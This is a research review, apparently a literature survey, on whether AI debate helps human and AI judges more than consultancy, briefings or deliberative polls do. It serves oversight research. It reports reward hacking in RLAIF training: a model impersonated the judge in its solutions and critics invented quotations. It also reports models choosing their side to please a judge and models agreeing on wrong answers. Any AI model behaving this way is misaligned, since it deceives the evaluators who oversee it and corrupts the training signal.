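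*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes a typical design. Subjects read about a company, then produced alternative strategies and recommendations for it. Some received the traditional expert approach, based on staff experts' analyses and proposals. Others received one of the two conflict techniques, devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, and a control group received none of these. The material came in writing or on videotape. Earlier studies of the two techniques had produced conflicting results. After more than 20 years of research, Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that both improve group performance over expert approaches without conflict.

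The experts in these studies recommended a course of action, so they were more like an open consultant than a neutral briefing. The results suggest that a challenge improves on unopposed advice, which fits the finding that AI debate usually beats consultancy. We can't tell from them whether a challenge improves on a briefing that already lists the objections. The results also depend on how the researchers scored a strategy. A judge who has heard a plan attacked may produce a more cautious recommendation with more alternatives, and raters who value those qualities will score it higher whether or not the company would have done better.

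### Briefing and discussion in deliberative polls

Deliberative polls combine a briefing with a discussion, usually of a real policy. The organizers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions and give them balanced briefing materials. They then bring the participants together, usually for a weekend, to talk in small groups with trained moderators and to question experts who disagree with each other. At the end, they ask the participants for their opinions again.

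In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) separated the effect of discussing an issue from the effect of reading a briefing on it. In 2002, 133 people from the area around New Haven, Connecticut, considered whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share property tax revenue from new commercial developments. Everyone received a briefing on both issues beforehand. A random half discussed the airport first, and the others discussed revenue sharing first. The researchers surveyed everyone after the first session, when each half had read about both issues but discussed only one.

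J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomized trials, reports that people who had discussed revenue sharing had changed their opinions of it dramatically, while those who had only read about it had not. The option that would beat every other in a majority vote followed the same pattern. In each half of the participants, it changed from state-encouraged sharing to voluntary sharing over the period when that half discussed the issue.

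Discussing the airport had only a slight effect. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the preceding year and mentioned revenue sharing seven times, so most people had probably already heard the airport arguments. Farrar and colleagues report a similar tendency across seven deliberative polls, where the correlation between participants' prior knowledge and the average shift in opinion was −0.61. AI experiments on a famous dispute may therefore find almost no difference between debate and briefing simply because the judges already know the arguments.

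This isn't enough evidence to conclude that briefings don't work. Each half had only about 65 people, some may not have read the materials closely, and opposite shifts may have cancelled out in the average. The discussion sessions also included questions to panels of policy experts and advocates, so those who attended received new information too.

A larger experiment in Tanzania gave a similar result. *Deliberative Democracy and Resource Rents in Tanzania* (Birdsall, 2015) registered a plan to give people information about how the country could use its natural gas, and to invite a random subset of them to a national event with discussion and experts. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues) found that deliberation increased support for independent oversight of gas revenues, limits on government borrowing, and selling gas abroad instead of subsidizing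 fuel at home. It also reinforced the public's strong preference for spending the money quickly. Both that paper and *How should Tanzania use its natural gas* (Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues, 2017) reported that information alone had no significant effects.

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin*, reached the opposite conclusion about a citizens' jury on an environmental issue in Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. This was a single jury, and its information phase came first, when opinions had the most room to change. But Goodin and Niemeyer's explanation, that people do much of their deliberating in their heads while they take in information, is plausible.

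The results may be compatible, because "information" meant different things. A juror who spends a long time on an issue and knows she must discuss and decide it will probably think harder about it than someone who receives a leaflet. If AI researchers compare a half-hour debate with a page that judges skim, they will probably attribute a large effect to the contest when it comes from how much the judges thought. They could instead let judges question the briefing's writer, and give both groups the same amount of time.

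Discussion among citizens is also a poor stand-in for AI debate. The participants in New Haven had no assigned sides and nothing to win, and they could tell each other what the tax would mean for their own town. The change that followed shows that talking and listening can have more effect than reading, but not that the same people would have gained anything from watching two AI systems argue to win.

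### Two AI systems that try to agree

Another way to remove the contest is to keep both AI systems and ask them to cooperate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on expert-level multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and other academic subjects. They kept 620 cases in which two strong models had given different answers and exactly one was right. In debate, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which they differed, and each could adopt the other's answer. The conversation stopped when they agreed. The study also tested double consultancy, and used two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, as judges.

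| Condition | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The more accurate of the two models | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, models and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. Debate's 30-point advantage over a judge without help is misleading because the models' answers narrowed several options to two, one of which was right. A coin toss between those two would have scored 50%, and debate did no better. Debate also scored 8 points lower than double consultancy, though it had scored 2 points higher in the short-story experiment by Arnesen and colleagues. The competition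 between debaters seems to have hurt the weak judges in this experiment, who had no quotations from a hidden text to check.

The gain from cooperation comes mostly from the models. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on each set of questions, and in the conversations that Jiang and colleagues checked, GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Let *T* be the share of conversations that end in agreement on the right answer and *D* the share that end in disagreement. If the judge picks the right side of a disagreement with probability *q* under either method, then debate has an accuracy of *q* and disagreement resolution has an accuracy of *T* + *qD*. Cooperation is therefore better when

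*T*/(1 − *D*) > *q*

For disagreement resolution to do better than debate, the models have to be right when they agree more often than the judge is right when choosing between them. This is easier with a weak judge. For the first pair of models, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger groups of judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse.

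Sometimes the models agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On the hardest questions, from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, discussion led GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong answer about 60% of the time. Judges were right 57% to 58% of the time when they read the models' separate cases, but only about 38% of the time after the models had reached agreement.

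The models' stated confidence wouldn't have helped anyone spot their wrong answers. They reported high, medium or low confidence, which the researchers scored as probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A model that reports high confidence has a squared error of 0.06 when it is right and 0.56 when it is wrong. GLM-4.6 averaged about 0.07 and 0.54, so it must have reported high confidence nearly every time, whether it was right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues interpret the lower error on right answers as better calibration, but a model that always reported high confidence would show the same gap.

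If two AI systems both answered "yes" on the carbon tax, the panel member could not tell from their agreement alone whether the evidence supported it, they had learned the same mistake, or their developers had trained them toward similar values. If she accepts their agreement as readily as the judges did in this experiment, she will have let the AI systems decide the part of the question that depends on values.

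The search for a crux could be more useful to her than the agreement. Suppose a report from the two systems shows that they agree on the figures for fuel spending and emissions but differ on how much weight to give people not yet born. She would then know that the weighting is hers to decide. A briefing writer could use such a report to avoid spending half the page on undisputed facts.

She would still have to trust the report. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they consider debate and disagreement resolution similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. But a debater wins by exposing the other's tricks, an incentive that a cooperating model lacks. A dishonest partner could concede every point except the one that matters to it.

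## What did the comparisons find where the answers were known?

Even without an answer key, researchers can measure how many answers judges change, how closely they follow their adviser and how much more confident they become. In experiments from 2025 and 2026 that had an answer key, judges who scored higher on these measures were often no more accurate. Debate helped human judges, mainly because they gave up fewer right answers than people who heard a consultant, but it helped only some AI judges.

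### Following the consultant

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued for three rounds, either as a consultant with an assigned side or as two debaters, and could cite reference sources. The judges answered true or false before and after each session.

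Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Without an answer key, the researchers would have seen only how often judges changed their answers, which was in 37% of consultancies and 26% of debates. Anyone who took those changes as a sign of learning would have wrongly favored consultancy.

The following rate would have been just as misleading. The study's counts show how often judges ended up on the consultant's side.

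| Judge's first answer | Consultant's side | Sessions | Judge ended on the consultant's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the consultant's | Right | 135 | 121 |
| Same as the consultant's | Wrong | 90 | 73 |
| Opposite to the consultant's | Right | 83 | 62 |
| Opposite to the consultant's | Wrong | 140 | 71 |

Before the conversation, judges agreed with the consultant in 225 of the 448 sessions (50%), as expected when a coin toss decides which side the consultant argues. Afterwards they agreed in 327 (73%), but their accuracy fell by about one point, to 60% (269 sessions).

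Judges who initially disagreed with the consultant were more likely to switch to its answer when it was right (75%) than when it was wrong (51%). But most judges had started with the right answer, so consultants arguing for the wrong answer had more people to win over. They converted 71 judges, while consultants arguing for the right answer converted 62. A few judges also moved away from a consultant they had agreed with. In total, 79 answers went from wrong to right and 85 from right to wrong, a difference small enough to be chance. In the debates, 74 answers went from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong.

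The overall figures combine two groups who responded differently to consultancy. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0% among people with mainstream views and rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among skeptics. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy among people with mainstream views, but only 5 points higher among skeptics, and that 5-point difference could be due to chance.

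Consultancy also left people overconfident. Judges reported their confidence from 0 to 100, and Rahman and colleagues checked these figures against the correct answers using the Brier score, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who reported 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies. Even people with mainstream views who stuck to a wrong answer became about 20 points more confident after talking to a consultant, compared with 10 points after a debate.

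Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn over time which AI assistants to distrust, using questions about science, logic and probability. Each participant discussed five questions with the same assistant, which argued for the right answer always, half the time or never during the first four conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, consistently unhelpful assistants persuaded them 48% of the time and helpful ones 38%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Members of an advisory panel can't get this kind of feedback about the fairness of a carbon tax, so they could consult the same AI system for years without learning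 how far to trust it.

### Keeping right answers

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and exoplanets. The researchers deliberately chose subjects less familiar than COVID-19, on which almost everyone has an opinion. For each of 100 questions, they wrote one true statement and one plausible false one. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for these statements in three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn in debates. Each person judged one session.

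Debate made people 16 points more accurate, while consultancy did not improve accuracy. But consultancy again swayed people more. It led 43% of them to change their answers, compared with 25% for debate, and raised average confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate.

The table breaks down the changes in both experiments. "Right answers lost" is the share of people who started with the right answer and gave it up, and "wrong answers corrected" is the share who started with the wrong answer and gave it up.

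| Claims | Condition | Answers changed | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 37% | 31% | 46% |
| COVID-19 | Debate | 26% | 15% | 45% |
| Science and technology | Consultancy | 43% | 44% | 41% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 25% | 11% | 35% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was that people kept more of their right answers. It did not correct a larger share of wrong answers in either experiment. People probably kept more right answers because someone who starts with the right answer always hears a debater defend it, whereas in half of consultancies they hear only the case against it. This fits the results of Michael and colleagues, whose consultants did most of their damage when defending the wrong answer.

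These figures also suggest that people weren't simply guessing again. Random second guesses would change the same share of right answers as of wrong ones. In the debates on science and technology, people changed 11% of their right answers and 35% of their wrong ones, so guessing can account for only a small part of the improvement. But these percentages come from only 92 people, four of whom gave up a right answer.

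Among people who had read a debate, more confident verdicts were more often right. Overall, 61% of their verdicts were right, including those from people who went on to discuss the debate in a group, compared with 74% of verdicts given with at least 75% confidence. But confidence was no help in comparing debate with consultancy, because people were more confident on average after a consultancy (73%) than after a debate (68%), even though fewer of them were right (49% compared with 58%).

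Group discussion had a similar effect to consultancy. In one experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their confidence rose from 66% to 71% during the discussion, but their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. An advisory panel that discusses a debate may therefore become more certain without becoming more accurate. Majority votes among three people who had seen the same debate but had not discussed it were 62.5% accurate, up from 43.1% before the debate.

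The researchers also tested whether another group could use what they learned from a debate to answer a different question on the same topic. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight. After the debate, 58.4% chose correctly. That matches the accuracy of people asked about the question they had seen debated, but with 89 participants the result could also be due to chance.

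### AI judges that moved further toward their assigned beliefs

AI judges already knew most of the answers, which left little room for debate to improve their accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before reading any debate. The researchers therefore told some AI judges to believe a true general statement about the topic and others to believe a false one, such as the claim that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably exceed the speed of sound. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy under each instruction.

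| Belief given to the judge | Before and after consultancy | Before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
| False | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

Consultancy moved both groups toward 50%. The consultant was right half the time, so this would happen if judges sometimes gave in to the consultant. Debate moved each group further toward the belief it had been given. These shifts could have been chance, but they were larger and statistically significant when the final question was on a different part of the same topic. Judges given the true belief went from 89% to 96%, and those given the false belief went from 15% to 6%.

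A debate always includes an argument for what the judge already believes. A judge inclined to keep that belief can use the argument to dismiss the other one. In half of consultancies, the judge hears only the case against its belief and has to find its own reasons to keep it. So although presenting both sides protects right answers, it can also protect wrong ones.

The instructions may have exaggerated this effect. They asked the judges to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may just have been following the first instruction. The effect also depended on the model. GPT-5.2 behaved like Claude Sonnet 4, and its accuracy with a false belief fell from 17% to 6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%.

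Results were also mixed for AI judges without an assigned belief. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Accuracy fell from 72% to 48% for the much smaller Gemma-3-4B.

Averaging over Claude Sonnet 4's two groups hides nearly all of this, because overall accuracy only went from 52% to 51%. If AI judges with different assigned views evaluated debates about the carbon tax, researchers might likewise find that overall support had stayed the same while the two camps had moved apart. Without an answer key, they could measure the gap but not tell which camp was moving toward the better answer.

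Agreement among AI judges was no better a guide to the right answer. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44% when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority, so the copies mostly settled on the answer that already had two votes.

Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and it reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew those details. But its verdict matched that of the person it was imitating in only about two-thirds of debates. A stand-in that is right more often than the person is an improvement when the claim is factual, but on the carbon tax, one that disagrees with panel members a third of the time would bring in values that aren't theirs.

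### Approving fewer wrong answers

In the experiments so far, a coin toss decided which side the consultant argued. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* instead compared debate with open consultancy, in which a strong model defended its own solution and a weaker judge approved or rejected it. Debate added a critic that could agree or disagree. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all fully visible to the judge.

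The table shows the judge's two kinds of error as percentages of all tasks, first with consultancy and then with debate.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
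| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, mostly because judges stopped approving wrong answers. Approving a wrong answer is the more harmful error in training because it teaches the model to produce more like it. The researchers' main measure, the average of the F1 scores for spotting right answers and for spotting wrong ones, rose by 14 to 16 points for these pairs and hardly changed for the other two.

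The split is consistent with the condition that the critic must be better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers. In the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw the criticism scored within 3 points of the critic on the same measure. Five pairs are too few to establish the condition, but it remains plausible.

Debate's lead over consultancy can shrink because consultancy has improved, not because debate has got worse. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B and kept the same transcripts, debate's lead fell from 14 points to 3. Debate's score stayed at about 0.84, while consultancy's rose from 0.69 to 0.81, because the stronger judge could spot more of the errors without a critic's help. Without an answer key, researchers would see the two sets of verdicts become more alike but would not know which method had got better or worse.

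Approval rates can mislead in a similar way. In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved 7 to 9 percentage points fewer answers with debate than with consultancy, but the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.5 show why lower approval shouldn't be treated as a sign of better oversight.

| What Opus 4.5 saw | Answers approved | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed answer alone | 56% | 63% |
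| Consultancy | 86% | 70% |
| Debate | 78% | 81% |

The proposed answers were right about 60% of the time. On its own, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct answers to puzzles it couldn't solve. With debate, it approved more answers than it did alone but fewer than with consultancy, and it was more accurate than in either case. Nobody could tell from the approval rates alone whether approving more or fewer answers was an improvement.

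Rebuttals added almost nothing, since judges who saw only the proposed answer and the critic's opening statement did as well as those who read the full debate. In the three pairs that benefited, the two sets of verdicts agreed on 94% to 99% of tasks. Researchers could have learned most of this without an answer key, because rebuttals that change at most 6% of verdicts cannot change accuracy by more than 6 points.

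Replacing the critic with a second consultant that solved the problem separately didn't help either. Researchers tried this on two programming pairs, and it made no clear difference for the pair with the larger judge and made the smaller judge worse. In this setting, a second model arguing for its own solution was a poor substitute for one that checked the answer.

### Training a model to win approval

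All of these judges faced models that had not been trained against them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* examines the effects of repeatedly training a model to persuade the same judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. In the single-player condition, the model wrote a solution, a weaker model judged the solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favorable verdicts. In debate, a second copy of the model criticized the solution and received the remaining share as its reward. The judge never changed during training. Except in a separate comparison run, the researchers used the right answers only to measure accuracy.

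In the single-player condition, accuracy on new mathematics problems rose with training to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Nothing in the approval figures showed when accuracy had peaked. Developers training a model to give advice on carbon taxes would see only the approval, so they would not know when to stop training.

This condition resembles the trained open consultancy that Fabien Roger proposed as a rival to debate. His toy model assumed that the AI could not predict which cases would mislead the judge. Here the AI learned what misled the judge and used it on almost every problem. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. The judge also checked less, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Anyone reading the transcripts could have noticed both changes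 without knowing the correct answers.

Debate delayed this decline. The judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7% instead of collapsing. A model rewarded directly for right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the single player and that model. Slower training may explain some of the delay, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on writing solutions. It is a less convincing explanation for the higher peak.

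The critic learned to exploit the judge too. It raised petty objections to the wording of problems, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was right, even when its instructions told it to. In early trials without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. The researchers fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, but acknowledge that criticisms this short can't always explain a subtle error. They now think that a model trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

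Rebuttals helped here only when the researchers weakened the judge, which they did by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. Critics then learned to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver rebut them kept the judge reliable for longer and made the solutions more accurate. A finding that rebuttals add nothing may therefore hold only for judges who can check the arguments themselves, or for models that haven't yet learned to bluff.

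### Carrying the results over to questions without an answer key

These experiments give some idea of what to expect from a debate about the carbon tax. Let *u* be the share of judges who start with the right answer, *g* the share of wrong answers that debate corrects and *h* the share of right answers that it overturns. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *u*)*g* − *uh*

Accuracy rises only if *u* is below *g*/(*g* + *h*). In the COVID-19 debates, *g* was 45% and *h* was 15%, which puts the limit at about 75%. For people judging science and technology, the limit was 77%. Claude Sonnet 4, without an assigned belief, corrected 18% of its wrong answers and abandoned 10% of its right ones, so its limit was about 63%. It started at 85% and became less accurate because it had many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, even though it was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to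 abandon a right one.

Suppose 40% of the panel favor the tax before a debate. If the rates from the COVID-19 experiment apply, the debate will raise accuracy by 21 points if "yes" is right and by 9 points if "no" is right, so the researchers can expect a gain without knowing the answer. But if 90% of the panel already agree, the same rates predict a loss of 9 points when the majority is right. Debate is therefore less risky on questions that divide the judges than on those where nearly everyone agrees.

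This prediction depends on debate correcting wrong answers more often than it overturns right ones, which may not be true for the tax. If 45% of the tax's opponents switch sides and only 15% of its supporters do, we can conclude that the tax is the right choice only by assuming that people are more likely to switch to the better answer than away from it.

One reason for doubt is that the judges in these experiments could usually weigh claims against evidence, such as scientific papers, test cases and steps in a calculation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that without objective evidence like this, AI judges may find it much harder to tell plausible or flattering arguments from sound ones. Presentation can sway people even when they have facts to weigh. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) shifted people's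 verdicts on detective stories by 8.6 points toward whichever side used manipulative rhetoric, whether or not it was right.

The wording of a question can also cause trouble. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used a popular programming benchmark before settling on its main tasks. The researchers later found flaws in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks, most often an instruction with more than one reasonable reading. One task asked for a list as long as the number of days in a period, counting both the first and the last. For January 1 to January 10, both debaters produced ten entries and the judge approved, but the benchmark's test required nine. Rewriting the instruction could fix that. With the carbon tax, one panel member may take "fair" to mean fair between rich and poor, and another may take it to mean fair between generations. If a debate leads someone to switch from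 one meaning to the other, her verdict may change even though she has not answered either question better.

Debate may also be less good at changing strong opinions. In the science and technology debates, people who started out less confident improved by about 4 points more than the others, though this could be chance. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate corrected 33% of the wrong answers that people had given with high confidence and consultancy corrected 42%, which is also not a clear difference. If debate is less good at changing firm views, it will more often leave people's views about the tax in place, whether they come from careful thought or stubborn prejudice.

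*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that subjective questions need measures other than accuracy, such as bias and fairness.

The requirement that the critic be better than the judge is also hard to check on such questions. Developers could test a critic on past tax bills by counting how often it notices that a promised payment to households is missing, and could test whether panel members follow up its objections or just accept them. A critic that passed would probably help with the factual parts of the carbon tax question. It might still be no better than the panel member at deciding how much people today should pay for people not yet born, and there are no past answers to compare them on.

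## What have comparisons on moral and policy questions found?

No published experiment on a moral or policy question appears to have compared people's judgments under all four conditions: a debate, a single advocate, a neutral briefing and no arguments. Carro and colleagues ran AI debates and consultancies on moral dilemmas, but with an AI model as the judge. Other teams measured how people's political opinions changed after they talked to one AI system. In those experiments, most of the change depended on factual claims, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

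### AI debates about moral dilemmas

Carro and colleagues started with 300 subjective questions. Most asked about a short scenario, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass the exam. Others asked for an opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The AI models o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash argued, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged.

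The team measured what each model already believed by asking it every question five times and taking its most common answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that a model no longer answered consistently, leaving 145. The team acknowledges that consistency is only a rough sign of belief. Dropping these questions also probably removed many of the most finely balanced ones, where a debate might have mattered most.

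In some sessions, a model could choose its side after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it. For example, a model that put duty above revenge would read that the judge was vindictive. The models often switched from their own answer to the one this judge would prefer, but rarely did so without a description. This is another problem for open consultancy on questions of value. A consultant that knows a panel member dislikes taxes may argue against the carbon tax for that reason, and she then learns nothing about the tax from its choice of side.

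All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own belief, both as debaters and as consultants. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but a simpler explanation is that the judge may already share the debater's belief. Some of the scenarios have an answer that almost everyone would give, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. If the debater and the judge both think the answer is no, the debater will win more often with "no" even if believing it doesn't improve its argument. Each model argued both sides of every question, which makes the comparison between models fair but doesn't remove this problem. A better test would compare how often judges accept the same answer from a model that believes it and from one that doesn't.

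The team also had GPT-5 compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5 rated the arguments *against* the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. An unpopular answer may also need more explaining. Either way, researchers who used these quality ratings in place of an answer key would have favored the side that tended to lose.

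Speaking order also affected who won. In half of the debate formats, the second debater could read the first one's speech before replying, and so had the last word in every round. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates, and in five of the six pairs the second debater won significantly more than the 145 expected by chance. Researchers can detect this bias without an answer key, because speaking order has nothing to do with who is right. To avoid it in a debate on the carbon tax, they could have both debaters write at the same time, or run the debate twice with the order reversed.

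The judge usually gave the same verdict on a question regardless of who argued or how. The table shows how often it gave its more common verdict, and how often a judge tossing a coin would have done so. The coin toss figures differ because the judge gave a different number of verdicts per question in each format.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Share for the more common verdict | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
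| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, one after the other | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, both at once | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The consultancy figure puts a limit on the assigned-side effect. Consultants argued for each answer in half of the sessions. If a share *s* of all verdicts went to one answer, the judge must have chosen that answer at least 2*s* − 1 of the time even when the consultant argued against it. The assigned-side effect therefore can't be more than

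1 − (2*s* − 1) = 2(1 − *s*)

which averages about 45 points here. So the consultants may have had a lot of influence, but on most questions the judge leaned one way whoever was arguing.

Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts. They measured the debaters' beliefs but never asked the judge the 145 questions without arguments, so they can't rule out that one side had the better arguments on most questions. The judge also never read a neutral summary. The experiment therefore can't show whether debate changed the judge's mind, or whether a balanced account would have changed it in the same direction. The stability figures also cover each format separately, so debate and consultancy could each have been stable while favoring different answers.

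*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) did include an unaided condition. It compared AI models' opinions on political, religious and historical questions with and without arguments for one side. Most opinions that started out negative or neutral stayed that way, which makes it more plausible that Carro and colleagues' judge also kept to its existing views. Cases where a model never adopted the argued side were more common when it had to answer yes or no than when it had to agree or disagree.

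People may not respond like these models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that, on factual questions, debate helped human judges much more reliably than AI judges. The nearest human test on questions of opinion is in *Bias in the Mirror* (2024), in which 20 people scored their agreement with statements before and after reading debates GPT-4 held with itself. The study was designed to compare the biases of people and models, and with so few readers it provides little evidence about how debate compares with other ways of informing people.

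### Deliberative polls as a standard

Hewitt and colleagues used human participants and real policies, but no debates. Their study covered 65 proposals on 12 topics, including taxes, energy, voting and the design of chatbots. Each of the 4,088 participants, all in the United States, gave their views on proposals from one topic. Three-quarters then discussed that topic with one of six AI models, and the rest talked to a model about travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, so the conversations were closer to a neutral briefing than to consultancy, although nobody could vet the replies in advance.

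About 44% of those who discussed the policies said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift on each proposal with the shift in an earlier deliberative poll on the same proposal. The two were positively associated for the proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and those on chatbots (p = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no such association. The researchers conclude that discussing the policies caused the resemblance, and that thinking about the questions or using a chatbot did not. This is probably right, but the travel group was only a third as large, so a weak association would have been harder to detect.

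Opinions didn't become less polarized after the AI conversations, however. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was practically unchanged (+0.03 points on a ten-point scale), whereas it fell by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. Opinions in general became slightly more spread out, though the increase was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). In the polls, they had moved closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that AI models tell people what they want to hear more than fellow citizens do, but they didn't test this.

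People can become less polarized without judging any better. In Hruschka and Appel's *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (2026), chatbots argued against people's most polarized views and made those views less extreme. In Walter's *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), AI persuasion also narrowed disagreement on immigration and the war in Ukraine. Suppose supporters of the carbon tax put "yes" at 80% and opponents put it at 20%. If a consultant moves each camp 10 points by arguing against its view, the gap falls from 60 points to 40 whether or not the tax is a good idea.

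The case for using deliberative polls as a standard is that people can agree on a procedure even when they disagree about its result. A supporter and an opponent of a wealth tax might both accept a deliberative poll as a fair way to form an opinion. Hewitt and colleagues argue that if an AI system changes opinions in much the same way, that is some reason to think its influence is acceptable. They call this a *prima facie* case and warn developers not to train models to match the polls.

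They also note several limits. Somebody still has to choose what goes into the briefing materials. The standard comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data come from the United States. Polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. An AI system might also do better than a poll by telling people something important that the poll's participants never heard, in which case matching the poll would be a fault.

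Similar average shifts also don't show that people reasoned in the same way. An AI model that repeats the best-known arguments for solar power will probably move opinion in the same direction as experts who make those arguments at a poll, even if people think much less about the arguments when they hear them from the model. And the comparison depends on what the poll covered. If a poll raised support for the carbon tax by 8 points, a briefing by 7 and a debate by 15, the briefing would be closer to the poll. The debate might still have served the panel better if it gained the extra 7 points by bringing up a bill that the poll's organizers had overlooked.

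### How much of the effect comes from facts

Persuasion experiments can help separate the effect of information from the effect of advocacy, because researchers can tell an AI system which kinds of argument to use. In the largest such experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI that was trying to persuade them. A plain instruction to be persuasive shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and an instruction to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points. An instruction to reframe the issue in moral terms worked less well than the plain one.

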